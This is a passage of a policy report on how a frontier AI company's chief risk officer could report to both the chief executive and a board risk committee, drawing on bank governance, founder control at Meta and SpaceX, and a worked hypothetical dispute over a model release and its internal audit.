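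Like a bank's CRO, an AI company's CRO can warn of legal trouble. SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, and its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among laws that may impose safety and governance duties. The EU and California can already penalise developers, but neither regularly sends examiners to judge whether the CRO is competent and whether anyone listens to them, as supervisors did at Silicon Valley Bank. A CRO who thinks the company's own risk thresholds are too lax may also have no official threshold to cite against them.

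Outside testers give a chief risk officer less support than a bank supervisor does. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results. They also report that testers who see only a model's outputs tend to miss risks.

The case for a reporting line to the board is stronger when the CRO has little outside backing, because the board may be the only body with authority over the chief executive that will hear the CRO. But directors then also have less reason to act on the CRO's warnings than bank directors, who know that a supervisor may later ask what their committee did about them.

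### Founders and parent companies

A committee's power over the chief executive depends on what happens if the chief executive ignores it. Normally the full board can order a delay, and can dismiss a chief executive who disobeys. The threat of dismissal is much weaker if the chief executive holds most of the shareholder votes. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, told Wang and Binnie of Reuters that the board usually decides whether to remove a chief executive, and that controlling shareholders rely on their power to replace the board.

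Meta fits that description. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, is both chairman and chief executive. According to a shareholder proposal, PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, he has more than 61 per cent of the votes but only 14 per cent of the economic interest. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) lists every other nominee for the board as independent. Those directors are formally independent of management and could vote to stop a release, but Zuckerberg, as controlling shareholder, could then vote them out.

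SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and began trading publicly on 12 June (Bloomberg Government, *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, 2026). Elon Musk, its chairman and chief executive, held 85.1 per cent of the votes before the share sale (Council of Institutional Investors, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering*, 2026). Under the terms SpaceX proposed, only holders of a special class of shares, most of which he owns, could remove him from either post. Three pension fund leaders objected that this made him "unfireable without his own consent" (Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, *Letter to SpaceX re*, 2026).

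SpaceX also planned to use exemptions from the rules requiring a mostly independent board and a fully independent pay committee. The directors who decide a CRO's bonus there might therefore not be independent either. The CRO might still persuade Musk through reports, but a risk committee that failed to persuade him would have no reliable way to stop him.

The threat of a lawsuit would be weak as well. SpaceX's proposed bylaws, based on Texas law, let shareholders sue on the company's behalf only if they own at least 3 per cent of it. At the $1.75 trillion valuation reported in The Standard's *SpaceX IPO filing shows Elon Musk can retain board control*, that stake would be worth about $52 billion. Directors of founder-controlled companies don't always have that much protection. The shareholder proposal at Meta cites a $190 million settlement of claims that directors had failed to oversee how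 Zuckerberg and another executive handled privacy.

Public benefit status, which Anthropic and OpenAI have, gives directors a better legal basis for supporting a costly delay, but a founder who controls the shareholder vote can still remove them.

A controlling parent company can weaken a committee as a founder can, by replacing the subsidiary's directors. If the CRO reports to the parent's board instead, that board has to divide its attention between AI and other businesses, which at SpaceX include rockets and satellites. A parent can also strengthen a committee, as OpenAI's nonprofit does.

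Founder control is the strongest reason to doubt that banks' reporting arrangement would work at every AI company. Bank supervisors can act against a bank regardless of who owns its shares, but few outsiders have comparable power over an AI company.

### Harm to outsiders

A bank's failure can hurt the whole economy, but the bank's shareholders usually lose their money too. That gives directors some reason to listen to the CRO even if they care only about shareholders. With AI, the harm to outsiders could be many times larger than anything the company could lose.

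Suppose a company worth $500 billion expects to earn $1 billion from a release that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. The company can't lose more than its own value, so its expected loss is at most $500 million, and the release looks profitable. But the total expected harm is $5 billion. Even an independent committee that fully understood the CRO's warning might approve the release if it considered only the shareholders.

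The two groups may mean different things by risk. Ziosi and colleagues contrast a general management standard, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, with a safety standard, which defines it by the likelihood and severity of harm. A CRO who brings the first definition from a bank could write accurate reports that omit most of the danger to the public. Campos and colleagues think regulators, rather than companies, should ideally decide how much risk society will accept.

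This difference weakens the claim that reporting to the board protects the public. It also means the CRO should report possible harm to outsiders to the committee separately from possible loss to the company.

### Expertise on the board

A bank can recruit directors who understand risk from many retired bankers and supervisors. Far fewer people understand how to test frontier models, and many of them work for or have invested in AI developers. An AI company may therefore have to choose between an independent director and one who can understand the evidence.

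The four members of Meta's risk and strategy committee are a technology investor, a venture capitalist, the co-chair of Arnold Ventures and the head of the Ultimate Fighting Championship. None works mainly in AI safety, though they may be good judges of business risk. The committee's name is also misleading, because a separate audit and privacy committee oversees compliance for Meta's generative AI products.

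The shortage of experts weakens the line to the board, much as the directors' apparent lack of risk expertise did at Silicon Valley Bank.

### Before a release and between meetings

A bank's risk committee can examine a large deal before the bank signs it, and so generally before the bank is exposed to the risk. An AI company may be exposed before it has anything to release, such as when thieves steal a model during training or the model does damage while employees are using it. Campos and colleagues want companies to pause development if they can't achieve the safeguards that a model's abilities require.

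These early risks strengthen the case for the CRO also reporting to the chief executive, which gives the CRO access to training plans. If the CRO briefs the board risk committee only about launches, the committee will learn of some dangers too late.

The pace of releases causes a similar problem. Suppose a company spends three weeks on the final tests of a model, and its risk committee meets every 91 days, about as often as a large US bank's committee must. The chance that a scheduled meeting falls between the start of those tests and the launch is 21 in 91, or 23 per cent, so more than three-quarters of releases would go ahead without one. Meta's risk and strategy committee, set up in June 2025, met only twice that year.

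Banks can also get into trouble between committee meetings. Depositors brought down Silicon Valley Bank in two days. The pace of AI releases is therefore a good reason to let the CRO reach directors between meetings, but it doesn't weaken the case for reporting to them.

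## How would two reporting lines work inside an AI company?

An AI company could copy the banks' two reporting lines in one sentence of its rules, but to make them work it would also have to settle the committee's powers, the CRO's pay and resources, and what happens when the CRO and the chief executive disagree. The CRO's most useful power would probably be to force directors to decide, rather than a veto, which would make the CRO responsible for releases that executives should answer for.

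### The committee and its charter

The board must first decide whether its risk committee will only give advice or also make decisions. Risk Coalition's *Raising the Bar*, a guide for UK financial firms, treats the committee mainly as an adviser and recommends that its terms of reference define any decision-making power. If the committee only advises, the whole board remains responsible for accepting a risk, but a full board takes longer to assemble than three or four committee members. An AI company could let the committee decide whether to delay a release and let only the full board change the risk appetite.

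The Risk Coalition wants every member of the board risk committee to be an independent non-executive director. The "Frontier AI Governance Board" that Stelling and colleagues found in the safety framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, would not qualify, because its four members are company officers, including the general counsel and the head of technology risk. Such a group may do useful work, but a CRO can't appeal to it against management. A committee without insiders, however, may struggle to understand test results. It can hire its own technical adviser, who will be expensive and will need access to company secrets.

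A separate charter should define the CRO's job. Under the guide, the CRO drafts the charter, the committee approves it, and the risk team has no operational duties. At an AI company, the CRO's staff therefore couldn't build a model's safeguards, even if they were the best people to do it.

### Appointment, dismissal and pay

In the Risk Coalition's version, the board appoints and removes the CRO on the committee's advice, after consulting the chief executive. A company could add a rule that the committee must hear the CRO privately before any vote on dismissal. The drawback is that a chief executive may have to work with a CRO they no longer trust, and may respond by leaving the CRO out of discussions.

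Protecting only the CRO leaves the people who find problems unprotected. In late 2026, OpenAI defended its dismissal of AI safety researchers, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The researchers said the dismissals would make safety workers afraid to raise concerns. Whoever was right, a company could reduce that fear by having the CRO tell the board risk committee whenever the company dismisses someone who tests models for danger. Directors would also hear about some ordinary personnel disputes.

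A CRO's pay is harder to keep independent at an AI company than at a bank. The Risk Coalition counts a CRO as independent only if their pay isn't linked to the financial performance of the areas they oversee. AI companies often pay senior staff largely in shares, whose value depends on releases. Suppose a CRO has a salary of $1 million and shares worth $20 million. If the CRO's objection postponed a launch and the share price fell by 6 per cent as a result, the CRO would lose $1.2 million, more than a year's salary.

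The company could pay the CRO only in cash, but it would need a lot of cash to compete with other employers' share offers. Or it could pay in shares and hand them over several years after the CRO leaves. The CRO would then have less reason to worry about a brief fall in the share price and more reason to worry about a later disaster, though only as far as the disaster hurt the company. A CRO promoted from inside may already own shares, and could sell them on a schedule fixed in advance.

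### Computing power and access to models

A CRO who has to ask the head of research for computing power can run only the tests that the head of research allows. The research organisation METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) lists computing power among the resources that risk staff need. The draft follows the EU code, and METR doesn't present it as its own recommendation.

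The committee could reserve a share of the company's computing power for the CRO each year. If the company had 100,000 AI chips and reserved 1 per cent, the CRO would have 1,000. Researchers could borrow chips the risk team didn't need if they returned them within a day, though this would stop some experiments halfway. The committee would also have to check that the CRO had enough staff with the skills to design tests and run them on the chips.

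The Risk Coalition recommends "free and unrestricted access" to information, people and places. At an AI company, this access creates a security risk, because anyone who can copy a model can also leak it or have it stolen. Gomez and colleagues describe safeguards for internal auditors that would also suit a risk team. Staff could examine the most sensitive material in a secure environment with no outside connection, for a limited time and with a limited number of queries. These controls slow the work, so the company has to agree on them well before a launch.

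The CRO's team should get at least the access that outside evaluators get in METR's example: the most capable version of the model, a version with as few safeguards as possible, and any record of the model's reasoning. The version with few safeguards matters because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out for someone who gets past its safeguards.

### Reports, private meetings and urgent calls

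Under the Risk Coalition's guide, managers report their own risks to the committee, and the CRO gives a separate view on whether their account is complete and fair. The CRO also covers emerging risks, incidents and near-misses, breaches of risk appetite, and whether management's response is good enough. Two reports take more work than one, but a single agreed report would leave out the disagreements that directors most need to see. The chief executive shouldn't be able to edit the CRO's report but could attach a reply.

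Private meetings between the CRO and the committee should be a fixed item at every committee meeting. If they happen only when the CRO asks, the chief executive will take a request as a sign that something is wrong. The guide says these conversations should be non-attributable. That makes it easier for the CRO to speak, but the chief executive can't correct a mistake on the spot.

For emergencies, the guide gives the CRO direct access to the board chair, the committee, the external auditor and regulators. An AI company would need something more definite, such as two directors on call who must reply within 24 hours. Some calls will be false alarms, and part-time directors may want more pay for being available.

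### Four powers

A CRO with good access still needs a way to influence decisions. A company can choose what authority to give the CRO from among four powers, which differ in who is accountable for a release.

| Power | What the CRO can do | Who answers for the release | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Give an opinion that executives must consider | The executive who decides | Executives can ignore the advice |
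| Delay | Hold a release for a fixed time, such as 14 days | The executive who decides; the CRO answers for the delay | Repeated delays amount to a veto |
| Veto | Stop a release indefinitely | The chief executive and the CRO together | Executives can blame the CRO for anything the CRO let through |
| Force a board decision | Hold a release until directors decide | The directors and the chief executive | Directors have to settle technical disputes quickly |

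The Risk Coalition thinks risk staff should advise and challenge managers but shouldn't make, approve or authorise their decisions. If a company wants its CRO to approve decisions anyway, the committee should first consider how that would affect the CRO's ability to oversee them.

A veto has two drawbacks besides blurring accountability, even though it looks like the strongest protection. It gives the chief executive a strong reason to want a compliant CRO. A CRO may also hesitate to use it when the evidence is only fairly worrying, because blocking a major product over a doubtful test could end their career.

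To force a board decision, the CRO has to show only that the dispute is serious enough for directors to hear. The CRO also remains an adviser. The company has to decide what happens to the release if the directors don't reply in time. Holding it is safer, because otherwise a busy committee can approve it by doing nothing. One absent director may then prevent a launch, but the company can reduce that risk by naming substitute directors.

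### A disputed release

A hypothetical company can illustrate how the reporting line changes a decision. Its board has defined a catastrophe as a cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid for several days, and it accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that the company's new model will enable one. Campos and colleagues recommend limits like this, which attach a probability to a described scenario. According to Ziosi and colleagues, getting developers to apply such criteria consistently is still an open problem, so a competitor might accept far more risk.

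In a hypothetical case, an AI company is ten days from a launch. The research team estimates the risk at half the company's limit, while the CRO's team estimates it at three times the limit. Both teams calculate the risk by multiplying the same three quantities, but they disagree on the value of at least one of them.

| | Research team | CRO's team |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts to misuse the model each year | 10 | 10 |
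| Share that get past the safeguards | 1% | 6% |
| Chance that such an attempt causes a catastrophe | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Yearly risk | 0.5 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |

They disagree only about the safeguards. The research team tried 500 attacks written by its own staff, and 5 succeeded. The CRO's team hired outside specialists, who succeeded in 3 of 50 attempts. Their attacks were more realistic, but with so few attempts the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 17 per cent. The board's limit corresponds to 2 per cent. Another 200 attempts would narrow the range but take 20 days.

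Both teams are largely guessing at the other two numbers, so those numbers could be wrong even though the teams agree on them. METR's example framework bases its safety margins on how uncertain an assessment is. If this company required estimates to be at most a third of the limit, even the research team's figure would be too high.

Suppose first that the CRO reports to the head of research, who decides the CRO's bonus and has promised the launch. The head of research wants one agreed figure before anything goes to the chief executive, and suggests pooling the two sets of attacks. Together, 8 of 550 succeeded, or about 1.5 per cent, which brings the estimated risk down to 0.7 in 10,000. The easier attacks make up 500 of the 550, but the pooled figure looks like a fair compromise and the CRO gives way. The chief executive and the board read that the risk is within appetite, and the company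 launches on day 10. The company has no override to record because the CRO never formally objected.

If the CRO reports only to the chief executive, the chief executive sees both estimates. A cautious chief executive might order the longer test, and a line to the committee would then have added little. In this case, the chief executive thinks the specialists are much more skilled than most real attackers and decides to launch on day 10 with extra monitoring. That override may be sensible, but by choosing which estimate to believe, the chief executive has also decided whether the company is within the board's limit. Directors read in the next quarterly report that the risk was within appetite and that the CRO's team had suggested more testing.

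Now suppose that the CRO reports to both the chief executive and the committee, and can force a board decision.

1. **Day 0.** The CRO sends the estimate to the chief executive and the committee's chair at the same time, before negotiating with the research team.
2. **Day 2.** The chief executive hears both sides and overrides the CRO in writing. The record contains both estimates, the reason they differ, the CRO's objection in the CRO's own words and the chief executive's reasons. It also identifies the exact version of the model and describes what evidence would change the decision.
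3. **Day 3.** The CRO refers the override to the committee, which has five days to decide. The company can't launch until it does.
4. **Day 6.** The committee hears the CRO alone, then the head of research and the chief executive. Its technical adviser points out that the dispute comes down to whether the safeguards stop 98 per cent of skilled attacks.

The committee allows a release on day 10, but only to customers whose identity and purpose the company has checked. It expects this to cut serious attempts from ten a year to two, which lowers the risk to 0.6 in 10,000 even on the CRO's figures. All other customers must wait for the longer test.

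In that test, 7 of the 200 attacks (3.5 per cent) succeed. The risk of a full launch would be 1.75 in 10,000, lower than the CRO's estimate but still above the limit. Engineers spend ten days improving the safeguards, and in a second test 2 of 200 attacks succeed. The committee approves the full launch on day 57, nearly seven weeks late, knowing that the true rate could still be above 2 per cent.

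The committee could instead have sided with the chief executive. The company would then have launched to everyone on day 10, as it did under the other two reporting lines, and the directors would have had to answer for choosing the research team's estimate over the CRO's. They couldn't have accepted the CRO's estimate and launched anyway, because only the full board can raise the limit.

### How internal audit would test the arrangement

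An internal auditor would check whether people at the company behave this way. Gomez and colleagues call this a governance-level audit and say it covers release decisions, escalation and overrides. They consider it the cheapest and least disruptive kind of audit. Its findings also stay valid longest, because companies change their decision-making structures less often than their models. A yearly audit may therefore be enough. If the company released a model without the required safety approval, the auditor could begin an unscheduled review, which would take about six to eight weeks.

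Several of the tests that Gomez and colleagues suggest fit a release decision:

- Search the committee's minutes for releases that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns or dissent.
- Compare actual releases with the board's numerical risk limits, and look for breaches and exceptions.
- Look for cases in which the safety framework stopped or substantially changed a release.
- Check, with a cryptographic fingerprint, that the model the company released is the one it tested.

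At the invented company, an auditor could easily find the override under dual reporting by reading the minutes. If the CRO had given way to the head of research, the minutes would contain no sign of it, and the auditor would need the CRO's first draft and interviews with the people who ran the attacks. Gomez and colleagues consider such evidence essential because documents show only how a process should work. They cite Boeing's 737 MAX, where auditors found that staff had systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

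An auditor who looks only at governance can miss technical failures. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had risk registers and incident policies when hackers broke into its systems in 2017, but it hadn't fixed known weaknesses. The auditor of an AI company should also ask whether the research team's 500 attacks were too easy. Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief auditor who can bring in outside specialists for such questions. Auditors who used to work on safety would need a waiting period before examining controls they had helped design. If the company withholds technical evidence, the auditor should offer the board only limited assurance and explain why.

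Schuett warns that senior management can capture internal audit and that its value depends on the ability of individual auditors. The Risk Coalition forbids the chief auditor from reporting to the CRO and suggests an outside evaluation of the risk function every three to five years. An AI company could launch ten or more models in that time, so it would need more frequent evaluations.

### Independence only on paper

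Without regular independent checks, risk management can become "purely performative", as Campos and colleagues put it. An inquiry panel for Australia's bank regulator (APRA, 2018) found significant shortcomings in how the Commonwealth Bank of Australia's board oversaw non-financial risks such as money laundering. These shortcomings existed even though the bank had regular CRO reports, a board risk committee that shared members with the audit committee, and board committees that met eight or nine times a year.

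Directors can receive a lot of information and still be unable to use it. The Australian bank's main board report on operational risk concentrated on responses to regulators and contained little about emerging risks or whether existing ones were growing. An AI company's CRO could make a different mistake by sending 60 pages of test scores without explaining which result would justify a delay. One sign that directors can't use the reports is a year of minutes in which the committee "noted" every technical report and no director asked a question about any of them. An auditor could also ask each director to name the most important safeguard on the latest model. Blank or contradictory answers would suggest the same problem.

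A committee may also understand the reports but never disagree with management. APRA's panel heard that the bank's executives were hard to challenge because they were highly intelligent and optimistic. Internal auditors gave the bank's controls against money laundering their most serious rating in three reports between 2013 and 2016, and many of the same problems remained. Managers repeatedly extended deadlines for fixing audit problems, and the audit committee neither approved the extensions nor received regular reports on them. Repeated extensions without a committee's approval are a good warning sign. A year in which no decisions change is a weaker one, because managers may have improved their proposals before the meeting, which earlier drafts would show.

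The CRO can weaken the arrangement too, by bargaining with executives before objecting. Money Management's *Commbank enters EU after adverse APRA report card* quotes findings that an "overly collegial and collaborative working environment" left less room for constructive criticism at the Australian bank. Most disagreements between colleagues should end in an informal compromise, so a small number of formal objections proves little. It is more worrying if the CRO's first estimates regularly move towards the research team's before the committee sees them. The CRO could make these changes visible by filing the first estimate with the committee's secretary before talking to the research team.

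Finally, executives may make a decision before the CRO hears of the plan, or avoid the CRO's review altogether. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Sam Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. A company can guard against this by requiring any exemption in writing from the person who granted it. The clearest sign of an avoided review is a released model with no CRO assessment on file. To find late reviews, an auditor can compare the date of the first customer contract or launch announcement with the date the CRO learned of the plan. If the contract or announcement usually comes first, the CRO is reviewing commitments the company has already made.
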